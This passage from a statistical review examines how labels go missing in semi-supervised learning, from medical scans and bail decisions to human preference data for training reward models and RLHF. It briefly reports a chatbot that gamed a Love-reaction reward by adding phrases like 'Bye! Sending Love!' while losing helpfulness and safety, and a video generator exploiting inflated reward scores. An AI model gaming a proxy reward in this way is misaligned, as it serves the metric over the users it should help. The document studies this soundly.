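The published experiments provide little evidence about this situation. Sportisse and colleagues came close with a set of chest scans that includes a score for how hard each nodule is to see. They assumed that doctors label 90% of the obvious nodules and 10% of the subtle ones, but then averaged these rates within each class and removed labels at the averaged rates. Benign nodules lost 43% of their labels and malignant ones 8%, however hard they were to see. Removing labels at the original rates would have been a much harder test. With the averaged rates, their likelihood method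 was 85.8% accurate, against 84.9% for ordinary pseudo-labelling.

### Which mechanisms can the data identify?

If only the class matters, the scan example can be solved with school algebra. The weighted labelled cases must add up to the 500 patients with bright scans and the 500 with dark ones:

240/c₁ + 20/c₂ = 500,

60/c₁ + 80/c₂ = 500.

The only solution is c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 0.2. For the solution to be unique, the feature must be related to the class, since otherwise the two equations would contain the same information. There must also be at least as many feature values as classes. With three classes and only bright and dark scans, there would be three unknowns and two equations.

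The answer still depends on the assumption. Under MAR, among the same 1,000 patients, 92% of those with a bright scan and 43% of those with a dark one would be sick, and this description fits the data equally well.

Real labelling probably depends on both the class and the features. A doctor may skip blurred or ambiguous scans and also give priority to patients who seem ill for reasons that the scan doesn't show. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Wang and McLachlan, 2025) models this with a separate curve for each class, which gives the chance that a label is missing based on where the case lies relative to the boundary. The paper explains how to include the curves in the full likelihood but gives no conditions under which the data determine them. In the scan example, allowing a different labelling probability for each combination of scan and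 class would leave four unknowns and only two equations.

Miao and colleagues show that a "shadow variable" can supply the missing equations. This is a recorded variable that satisfies two conditions:

- Among cases with the same other features, it is related to the class.
- Among cases with the same class and the same other features, it is unrelated to whether the label is missing.

Their example is a study of children's mental health in which teachers' assessments were often missing, possibly because of what the teacher would have reported. Every child also had a parent's assessment. The parent's report is surely related to the teacher's, but it probably does not affect whether the teacher responds, given the teacher's own opinion and the other features.

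For the scans, a blood test could serve as the shadow variable if the doctors had not seen its result when they decided which scans to label. One could then solve the two equations separately for each type of scan, with positive and negative blood tests in place of bright and dark. But the second condition also rules out indirect links. If patients with a positive test look more unwell than others with the same disease and the same scan, and this affects which scans the doctors label, the blood test is not a valid shadow variable.

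In Sportisse and colleagues' model, all the features together act as the shadow variable. This is why they can identify the propensities and why their method fails when ambiguity affects labelling.

Assuming a simple formula for the mechanism isn't a reliable substitute for a shadow variable. Miao and colleagues note that identification can fail even with a normally distributed outcome and a logistic missing-data mechanism. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) also warns that identification is not guaranteed without a shadow variable. A formula can help when a shadow variable is available. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) notes that a parametric odds ratio can be identifiable even if the shadow variable has too few values for the general result.

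### When the decision-maker saw more than the data

Selective labels exist only where somebody's decision allowed them, and their presence often depends on the class even though nobody intended it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem using bail decisions as an example. A judge may take into account a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom, which is related to the outcome but is not in the data. Released defendants are then likely to be lower risks than detained ones with the same records.

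As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on released defendants therefore estimates the chance of an outcome among people for whom a human has already made a particular decision, which is not the chance it was meant to estimate. The paper proposes also learning from the experts' decisions when their consistency comes from real expertise, which helps only if the experts are right.

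Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, "contraction", compares an algorithm with human judges by using differences in how lenient the judges are. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that judges receive similar defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. A stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000, and 56 of those 700 fail to return. To evaluate an algorithm at the stricter judge's release rate, one starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 40 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm appears to do better than the stricter judge.

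The comparison is exact only if the algorithm would also have detained the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. It also can't evaluate release rates above 90%, because no judge in the example released a larger share of defendants.

Differences between judges also narrow the range of possible answers. If 90 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants fail to return, between 9% and 19% of all defendants would do so if everyone were released. The stricter judge's cases alone would only narrow the range to between 5.6% and 35.6%. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of variation. Their data include which of several decision-makers handled each case, but not everything the decision-maker saw. The judge's identity is an instrumental variable, the opposite of a shadow variable, because it affects whether a label exists but is unrelated to the class.

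Without such variation, the analyst must assume a limit on how much the unrecorded information could matter. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds on an algorithm's performance under such assumptions.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that when organisations consider AI for decisions that people now make, the data for evaluating the system come from the same decision process it is meant to improve. When judges see information that the algorithm does not, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers, and only for particular loss functions. It gets a single answer by assuming that the labels are MAR given the recorded features and that every kind of defendant has some chance of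 release.

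## Which human preferences go unrecorded, and how does that distort a reward model?

Developers of chatbots and video generators rely on human preferences because no formula can grade an essay or a film clip. They show people a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model to score responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the chatbot or video generator, known as the policy, so that its responses score highly. The training data leaves out most of the preferences people would express, often those where the two responses are almost equally good.

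### From comparisons to scores

The usual statistical basis is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a positive strength, and the chance that response A beats response B is A's share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the strengths as e^r, where r is the reward, which gives

Pr(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + e^(−d)], with d = r_A − r_B.

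The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the reward margin d. At a margin of 0 people split evenly, at 1.10 75% prefer A, and at 2.20 90% do. To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and minimise the sum of −log Pr(recorded winner preferred) over all comparisons.

The reward model is a logistic regression with a neural network in place of the linear function. Each case is a prompt with two responses, and the features x are their text. The class z is 1 if a person prefers A and 2 if they prefer B, and the label is the recorded preference. The margin is the log-odds, so a pair with a margin near zero is a borderline case.

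Two people can sincerely prefer different responses, whereas a patient either has a tumour or doesn't. If 75% of people prefer response A to response B, a vote for B from someone in the other 25% is a correct label, and the right margin between the rewards for A and B is 1.10, however many votes the developers collect.

### How comparisons lose their labels

Some annotators see no difference between the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), which introduced much of the current approach, discarded comparisons that people marked as incomparable. Some later projects record ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had annotators compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos and let them declare a tie on visual quality, motion quality or faithfulness to the prompt.

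Other projects offer no tie option, but ties come back when the votes are averaged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a public data set of 40,476 comparisons, each with three to five annotators. The annotators chose among six grades, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), or declared neither response valid. The developers then processed the votes as follows:

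1. They removed every comparison that any annotator had marked "neither response is valid".
2. They kept the three grades that agreed most with each other.
3. They removed the comparison if even these three grades differed by more than 2.
4. They averaged the three grades and rounded the result. Comparisons with a result of 0 are in the published data, but the developers did not train their reward models on them.

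The last step probably removes more multilingual comparisons than others, because multilingual grades cluster around 0 while grades for the other subjects peak near −2 and 2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied the multilingual annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

Disagreement between annotators is common in preference data before developers filter it out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two data sets for *Diverging Preferences*. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The published version of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because its developers left out those with high disagreement.

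Developers also drop pairs of similar responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). For one stage of training Llama 3, Meta used only pairs in which the chosen response was rated "better" or "significantly better". The developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst as a pair. With 32 responses to a prompt, this method uses one of the 496 possible pairs.

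Users of a finished product rarely give feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message.

Finally, nobody sees most pairs of responses. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, point out that a developer can generate plenty of responses but has no human labels for them, and that this makes the problem a semi-supervised one.

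These causes correspond to different missing-label mechanisms:

| Why the preference is missing | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the pair, and developers chose pairs at random | MCAR |
| Nobody saw the pair, and developers chose pairs by their text or by a score computed from it | MAR |
| The annotator declared a tie | MAR only if those who declare a tie would, when pressed, split in the same proportions as those who chose |
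| The annotator saw only a slight difference | Usually MNAR |
| Annotators disagreed | MNAR |
| The user did not click | MNAR |

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to choose which pairs to label on a limited budget. Labelling the most uncertain pairs first, as in active learning, reverses the usual pattern, but the labels are still missing at random (MAR) if the choice depends only on recorded data.

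If the model is too simple, the result can depend on how often each pair of responses is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy chooses among three responses but has only one adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others, it ranked the responses in the wrong order and the average reward fell below its starting value.

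### When silence counts as dislike

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a Love reaction. They treated messages without one as negative examples and raised the share of messages with one from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. This adds about 4.7 to the log-odds of every message, so it doesn't change their ranking.

It is harder to correct for users' choices about when to react. The reactions cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonds with the chatbot, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Suppose that 90% of users are pleased with a correction to their computer code and one in 1,000 of those clicks the heart, while 60% are pleased with a friendly goodbye and one in 100 of those clicks it. The goodbye then gets a heart from 0.6% of users and the correction from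 0.09%, so the log-odds of a heart are 1.9 higher for the goodbye, even though a smaller share of users liked it.

Elkan and Noto's correction for data with only positive labels would not help here, because it assumes that all satisfied users are equally likely to click.

Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a Love reaction. When they gave the Love score a large weight in training, Love reactions rose by 28% in a test with real users, but the scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the weight was too high, the chatbot also began adding phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions. This is good evidence that the model predicts these reactions, but they are only a proxy for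 satisfaction.

### What happens to ties

Declared ties can bias the margin in either direction, depending on what developers do with them. In a model by Rao and Kupper from 1967, an annotator perceives the margin with some random error and declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. This gives

Pr(A preferred) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(d − α))] and Pr(B preferred) = 1 / [1 + e^(d + α)].

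If the margin between responses A and B is 1.10 and the threshold is also 1.10, 50% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 40% declare a tie. At this threshold, equally good responses tie half the time. If developers drop the ties, the odds for A are 5 to 1 and the fitted margin is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If they make undecided annotators choose, and those annotators choose at random, A gets 70% of the votes and the fitted margin is 0.85.

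Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that forced random choices always shrink the margin in this model. With ν = e^α, the reduction is at most log[(1 + ν²) / (2ν)], or 0.51 in the example. A developer who drops every "slightly better" vote also inflates margins, because the same model applies, with α as the point where "slightly" ends.

Dropping ties isn't always harmful. In another model, published by Davidson in 1970, the odds among annotators who choose are exactly e^d, so discarding ties leaves the Bradley–Terry margin unchanged. Developers can't easily tell which model is closer to the truth if the ties have already been removed from their data.

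### How unanimity inflates the margin

Filtering by agreement has a stronger effect. As with the unanimous medical experts, keeping only unanimous votes multiplies the log-odds by the number of voters, and here the log-odds are the reward margin. If a share p of people prefers A and developers ask three of them, chosen independently, the results are:

| Share preferring A | True margin | Chance of keeping the pair | A's share of the kept pairs | Fitted margin |
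|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 26% | 65% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 44% | 96% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 99.9% | 6.59 |

When a dataset keeps only the pairs on which all k annotators agree, the discarded labels are missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose each annotator independently chooses A with probability p, and take the first annotator's vote as the label. If the label is A, the pair is kept only when the other k − 1 annotators also choose A, which has probability p^(k−1). If the label is B, the probability is (1 − p)^(k−1). The chance of keeping a label depends on the label itself, so collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias.

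A majority vote has a similar but weaker effect, even if developers keep every pair. With three annotators and p = 75%, the majority chooses A 84% of the time, which gives a margin of 1.69. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the three most similar of five grades, which will tend to come from the majority. If only the direction of the votes mattered, the label would be the majority vote of all five annotators, and the margin would be 2.16.

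All this assumes that the annotators vote independently. If they share a habit, such as favouring long answers, their agreement is weaker evidence and the multiplier is smaller. If all three always voted alike, the multiplier would be 1.

Inflated margins do not change which response has the higher score, so a reward model's accuracy can stay the same while its margins triple. The policy does change. RLHF typically maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy for this objective gives a response y a probability proportional to

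(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Tripling all rewards has the same effect as dividing β by three. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the policy produces A 75% of the time with the true margin and 96% of the time with the tripled one. The other response, which a quarter of users prefer, then appears only 4% of the time.

Tripling β would undo the inflation if it were the same everywhere, but the number of annotators varies between data sets, and developers often combine several reward models. If they add the scores of a helpfulness model trained on unanimous pairs to those of a safety model trained on single votes, helpfulness counts three times as much as they intended.

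### What experiments show about keeping ambiguous pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared majority labels with individual votes. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on each kind of label and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per data set. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs and measure | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
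|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on all votes | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

Majority labels made the models more confident, as the calculation predicts, although the effect was small on HelpSteer2. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much with 500 test pairs.

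Using every vote did not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. All four models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models had apparently learned which response people tend to prefer, but not how much they disagree.

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied how including tied pairs affects the policy. They had a language model produce 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They then compared DPO on the clear pairs alone with DPO on both kinds together, and did a similar comparison for summaries.

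Adding the tied pairs made the policy worse at nearly every distance from its starting point, and the best systems all came from clear pairs alone, which supports the usual practice of dropping ties. But training on clear pairs alone also produced far more extreme margins. At one setting, the average margin on held-out clear pairs was 8.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 2.4 after training on both kinds. On held-out tied pairs, the average was close to 0 in both cases, but the standard deviation was 13.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 4.8 after training on both. A margin of 13 between two translations of almost equal quality implies odds of more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of one of them.

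Quality fell because plain DPO treats the translation with the marginally higher score in a tied pair as a clear winner. Two versions of DPO that include ties as a separate outcome trained on the same pairs without losing quality, and they kept the policy closer to its starting point.

In video generation, keeping ties has improved the policy more than the reward model's accuracy. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark individual videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility. Their standard reward model learned from pairs of one passing and one failing video. A second version also learned from pairs of two passing videos, which it treated as ties. They used each to train the same video generator.

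| | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity of the trained generator | Motion quality of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| With ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The ties roughly doubled the gain in human fidelity, which measures whether people in the videos look right, while the reward model's accuracy rose by less than one point. Lian and colleagues explain that without ties, the reward model can give a few passing videos extremely high scores, which the generator then learns to exploit. Both quality measures are automatic, and the researchers constructed the tied pairs themselves, so the result may not carry over to ties that annotators declare.

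Liu, Liu and colleagues used real ties and found that a plain Bradley–Terry model often gave sizeable margins between tied videos, while a model with a tie outcome kept those margins near zero. Both models were equally accurate on pairs with a winner, but the model with a tie outcome was clearly better when the test included ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same type of model for the same reason.

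### The case for filtering

Some disagreement is error, and a filter removes that too. Suppose everyone who reads two answers properly prefers A, but each annotator picks B by mistake 10% of the time. A single vote is then wrong in 10% of cases and three unanimous votes in about 0.1%, so the larger margin after filtering is closer to the truth.

If tastes really are divided, the same filter overstates the margin. With 75% preferring A and the same rate of slips, 70% of the recorded votes are for A, which lowers the margin from 1.10 to 0.85. Requiring three votes to be unanimous raises it to 2.54, a much larger error than the one the slips caused.

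The value of filtering therefore depends on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a pair could have more than one cause. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth. Factual mistakes or other defects in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. Most disputes were thus about taste or interpretation, but errors were involved in enough of them to matter.

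The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which filters recorded preferences with two reward models. The filter keeps a preference if both models agree with it and reverses the label if they do not. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. If the filter had mostly reversed honest minority votes on pairs with a 75–25 split, people would have agreed with only about 75% of the reversals, so many of the original labels must have been mistakes or very unusual opinions. A less accurate filter would do much more harm. With one reward model of the Skywork family, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals.

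*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on pairs classed as robust led to a better policy than one trained on the full data set. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also recommends filtering, after a simulation in which corrupted labels led to worse decisions. The simulation supports removing corrupted labels, but not removing honest votes on close pairs.

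*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small classifier to label preference pairs. Filtering out the less confident labels improved label quality only marginally while shrinking the data set faster, so the method labels every pair. In two of the three data sets, the classifier's errors were concentrated in pairs of responses of similar length, where preferences are most subjective.

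### Tests that leave out the close calls

Developers who filter their test pairs in the same way as their training pairs will not notice inflated margins. Take a pair on which 75% of people prefer A, and compare a correct model, which predicts 75%, with an inflated one, which predicts 96%. These are their average log losses, where lower is better:

| Test labels | Correct model | Inflated model |
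|---|---|---|
| Votes of randomly chosen people | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Unanimous votes of three people | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The inflated model looks twice as good as the correct one when scored on unanimous votes, but on ordinary votes its log loss is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead compares predictions with the share of people who chose each response. A model that always predicts the majority's choice with certainty has a squared error of (1 − p)² on each pair, where p is the majority's share. At p = 75%, that error is 0.0625. The inflated model's error is 0.046, which is not much better, and the correct model's is 0.

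Scores on clear pairs can also overstate a reward model's accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) reports 87% accuracy for its reward model on the half of its predictions with the largest margins. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average, but only after a rescaling fitted to half of the benchmark. Rescaling can correct uniformly inflated margins if it is fitted to ordinary votes, but it will leave them inflated if it is fitted to unanimous votes.

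Reward models can also produce ties, and how a benchmark counts them affects the models' ranking. According to *IsoVRBench* (2026), published benchmarks usually exclude tied pairs when calculating accuracy. VisionReward, a video reward model, tied on 21% of pairs. It ranked second of nine models, with 71.3% accuracy, when its ties were excluded, but seventh when they counted as wrong. PickScore, which had no ties, rose from fifth to second.

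## How can a reward model learn from comparisons without a recorded preference?

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns nothing from two responses that nobody has compared, for the same reason that logistic regression learns nothing from unlabelled cases. If σ is the logistic function and d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the probabilities that people prefer A and B are σ(d) and σ(−d). These add up to 1 whatever the rewards are, so the pair has no effect on the fit unless we make a further assumption.

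Pseudo-labelling relies on the reward model's confident predictions, and a generative mixture relies on the distribution of the data. Skip and tie models assume people decline to choose when two responses are about equally good. Doubly robust estimators require knowing how pairs came to be labelled.

### Pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots. Each case is a pair of short clips of movement, and a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at its time steps. In every training step, they combined a batch of labelled pairs with four times as many unlabelled ones. If the model gave one clip in an unlabelled pair a probability above 0.99 of being the better one (0.999 in some tasks), they treated that clip as the preferred one and trained on the pair. Otherwise they ignored the pair. They also cropped the clips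 at random, assuming this would not change anyone's preference.

In a task where the robot opens a window, a robot trained with 400 labelled comparisons matched one trained on the true reward. Without pseudo-labels and cropping, the same learning method had needed 2,500. However, the labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so every pair had a correct answer. Park and colleagues also had the program label mainly pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The hard pairs therefore received labels and the easy ones received pseudo-labels, whereas in human preference data the hard pairs often lack labels.

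He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, brought the method to language models:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs.
2. Use it to predict the preferred response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs in which one response has a probability of at least 0.8, and label that response as the winner.
4. Retrain on the labelled pairs and the kept pairs, then return to step 2.

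The experiments used public data sets with most of the labels hidden and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is marked.

| Starting model | Labelled pairs used | Accuracy before pseudo-labels | After three rounds | With every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
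| PairRM | none | 58.0% | 70.1% | – |

Pseudo-labels recovered most of the accuracy lost by hiding labels. The gain depends on how scarce labels are, and He and colleagues gave Llama3-8B only a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter would have left it little room to improve. PairRM needed no new labels because it was already a reward model.

Despite the overall gains, PairRM's accuracy on the benchmark's "Chat Hard" pairs fell from 53% to 43%. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary chat pairs favour long answers and the hard ones favour simple answers, so a small model improves on one at the expense of the other. Pseudo-labels can make this worse, because a model that confidently prefers long answers will label them as winners and then train on those labels. The larger Llama3-8B improved on both kinds of pair.

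### The threshold creates a new set of clear cases

A pseudo-label adds −log σ(|d|) to the loss, where d is the difference between the two responses' predicted rewards. This term keeps falling as |d| grows, so training on it widens whatever margin the model already predicts. Widening the margin does no harm if everyone would choose the same response, but it is wrong if people's tastes differ.

The error is easy to calculate for a reward model that is exactly right. Suppose the true margins in the unlabelled pairs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

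| Confidence threshold | Smallest margin kept | Share of pairs kept | Average share of people who disagree with the pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 14% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2% | 0.6% |

The pseudo-labels contain no disagreement. As with the expert who writes down the more likely class, the added cases separate perfectly, and only the original labels keep the margins from growing without limit. A higher threshold reduces the disagreement among the kept pairs, but it also leaves fewer of them, and those are further from the closely matched pairs. In He and colleagues' last round with Gemma-2B, about six in ten of the originally unlabelled pairs still had no pseudo-label.

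The dropped pairs are not evidence of small margins either, because the reward model itself chose them.

More confidence can be an improvement when a model starts out underconfident. He et al. found that Gemma-2B was underconfident after its first training on labels, and that its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies after three rounds of pseudo-labelling. This doesn't show whether the improvement would continue with more rounds, or whether it would hold on pairs where people are evenly split.

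### Later versions of pseudo-labelling

Some later methods change the test for confidence. *LEASE* (2024) trains several reward models and keeps a pseudo-label only if their average confidence is high and they agree. This removes errors that differ between the models, but not a bias they all learned from the same labels. *CoAct* (2026) samples several responses to a prompt and labels as preferred the one whose final answer occurs most often. It then separates the resulting pairs by how consistent the answers are and obtains outside labels for a few selected pairs.

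*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. Its reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then gives a verdict of +1 or −1. For each pair, the method averages eight verdicts, adds the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and takes the sign of the sum as the new pseudo-label. If the current verdicts favour response A by five to three and the earlier pseudo-labels favour response B by the same ratio, the sum is zero and the pair gets no label.

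With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. Evidently, a model can make better use of the information it already contains. But consistency cannot reveal a human preference that the model lacks, and it cannot rule out a habit such as favouring long answers, because a model can favour them consistently.

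In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label single responses instead of pairs. They score the winners and losers of the labelled comparisons, estimate the density of each group's scores, and find the cut-off that would misclassify the fewest responses. They then pseudo-label each unlabelled response as a winner if it scores above the cut-off and a loser if it scores below. Early in training, the labelled comparisons have most of the weight, which then shifts gradually towards the pseudo-labels.

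They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 611 labelled comparisons and 20,786 single responses. According to an AI judge that corrects for length, its answers beat those of a reference model 26.7% of the time. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. But with Llama3-8B and 1% of the labels, their method scored 14.8%, about the same as He and colleagues' method at 14.9%.

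Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some cut-off separates all the winners from all the losers if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart. This result offers limited reassurance because the required gap is large. For 611 comparisons, normally distributed scores and a probability of 95%, the gap must be about nine standard deviations, which would leave no borderline cases.

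The single responses may also provide information beyond the preferences inferred from them. They come from a data set made for training chatbots by imitation, so being in it is already a sign of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model adopts the step-by-step format of a similar response in that set. The main comparison did not include a method that simply trained the model further to imitate the same responses, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from inferred preferences.

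A small artificial test raises the same suspicion. When Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs, the method still reached 75.7% accuracy with ten comparisons. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the preference, so the accuracy must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the unlabelled data, the starting model or luck.

### Scores that cannot be compared between prompts

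Labelling single responses creates another problem, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores for a prompt does not change the predicted preference. A score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning across prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give an example in which the winner and loser score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both comparisons are right, but any single cut-off will misplace at least one response. Their remedy is to add a penalty proportional to

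[(winner's score + loser's score) / 2]²,

which pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. They then fit a rising curve for each user, which converts a score into the probability that the response would be on the winning side. A response becomes a pseudo-labelled case only if this probability is clearly high or clearly low, so this method discards ambiguous responses too.

Without the penalty, unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points in four settings. With the penalty, they raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, who had supplied only a few comparisons, accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. In a separate test with 20% of the labels flipped, the gain was 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same chatbots as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they came from other chatbots.

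The penalty makes scores comparable across prompts by assuming that each prompt's responses are equally good on average. If one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two poor ones, the penalty pulls both pairs towards the same average score. A high score then means that a response is better than its usual competitor, not necessarily that it is good. This matters less for Xu and colleagues, who only need the scores to rank responses to the same prompt.

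### Generative mixtures over responses

A mixture model uses unlabelled pairs in a different way, by modelling the texts as well as the preferences. Language models convert a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let v be the embedding of response A minus that of response B. Swapping the responses changes v to −v and a preference for A into a preference for B. If the order is random, the two classes, "A preferred" and "B preferred", are therefore equally common, and their distributions of v are mirror images of each other.

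Suppose that v is normal with mean μ when people prefer A and mean −μ when they prefer B, with covariance matrix Σ in both cases. By Bayes' rule the log-odds of A are

2μᵀΣ⁻¹v,

which is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a linear function of the embedding. The mixture also implies that unlabelled pairs follow an equal blend of the two normal distributions. The EM algorithm can then use them to improve the estimates of μ and Σ, and with them the reward.

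The benefit would be small even if all this were true. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained predicted 65% to 68% of individual votes. If the best possible model could predict 69%, the class separation would be 1, and by the earlier calculation almost 200 unlabelled pairs would be needed to replace one labelled pair. A million unlabelled pairs would therefore replace about 5,000 labelled ones. That could still be worthwhile, since generating text costs far less than asking people.

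The assumption of normality is harder to accept. Suppose a chatbot writes both responses independently and their embeddings are normally distributed around an average for the prompt, with the same spread for every prompt. Then v is exactly normal with its peak at zero, regardless of which responses people prefer. If we fitted a mixture to many such pairs, there would be no second component to detect, so μ would shrink towards zero and the model would predict a 50–50 split for every pair. The few labelled pairs would do little to prevent this.

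The earlier argument about cause and effect supports the same conclusion, because the texts cause the preference. An exception occurs when a hidden property shapes both the text and the preference. For instance, correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem may form separate clusters, and people generally prefer the correct ones. A mixture model is more plausible for single responses to such questions than for all pairs.

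Lee and colleagues' cut-off method is fairly close to a mixture model, since it estimates separate densities for winners and losers. But it estimates them only from the labelled comparisons, assigns each unlabelled response entirely to one group, and fixes the share of winners among the unlabelled responses in advance. A mixture model would give each unlabelled response a fractional weight in each group, use those responses to update both densities, and estimate the share of winners. With Mistral and 6,113 labelled comparisons, the win rate was 30.0% when the assumed share was one half, and about 26% when it was 10% or 90%.

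Some preference models use mixtures to represent people with different tastes. The model in *PerSPL*, for example, gives each user a personal blend of two to five shared reward functions. Its hidden components describe people, while those of the mixture above describe winning and losing responses. A mixture of tastes does not solve the problem of unlabelled pairs, because the probabilities of preferring A and B add up to 1 within every group and therefore also in the blend.

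### Skips and ties as evidence of a small margin

If somebody saw a pair and declined to choose, there is more to work with. The entropy-based mechanism of Ahfock and McLachlan carries over directly, with the reward margin as the log-odds. Let the chance of a skip be

q(d) = 1 / [1 + exp(−ξ₀ − ξ₁d²)], with ξ₁ < 0,

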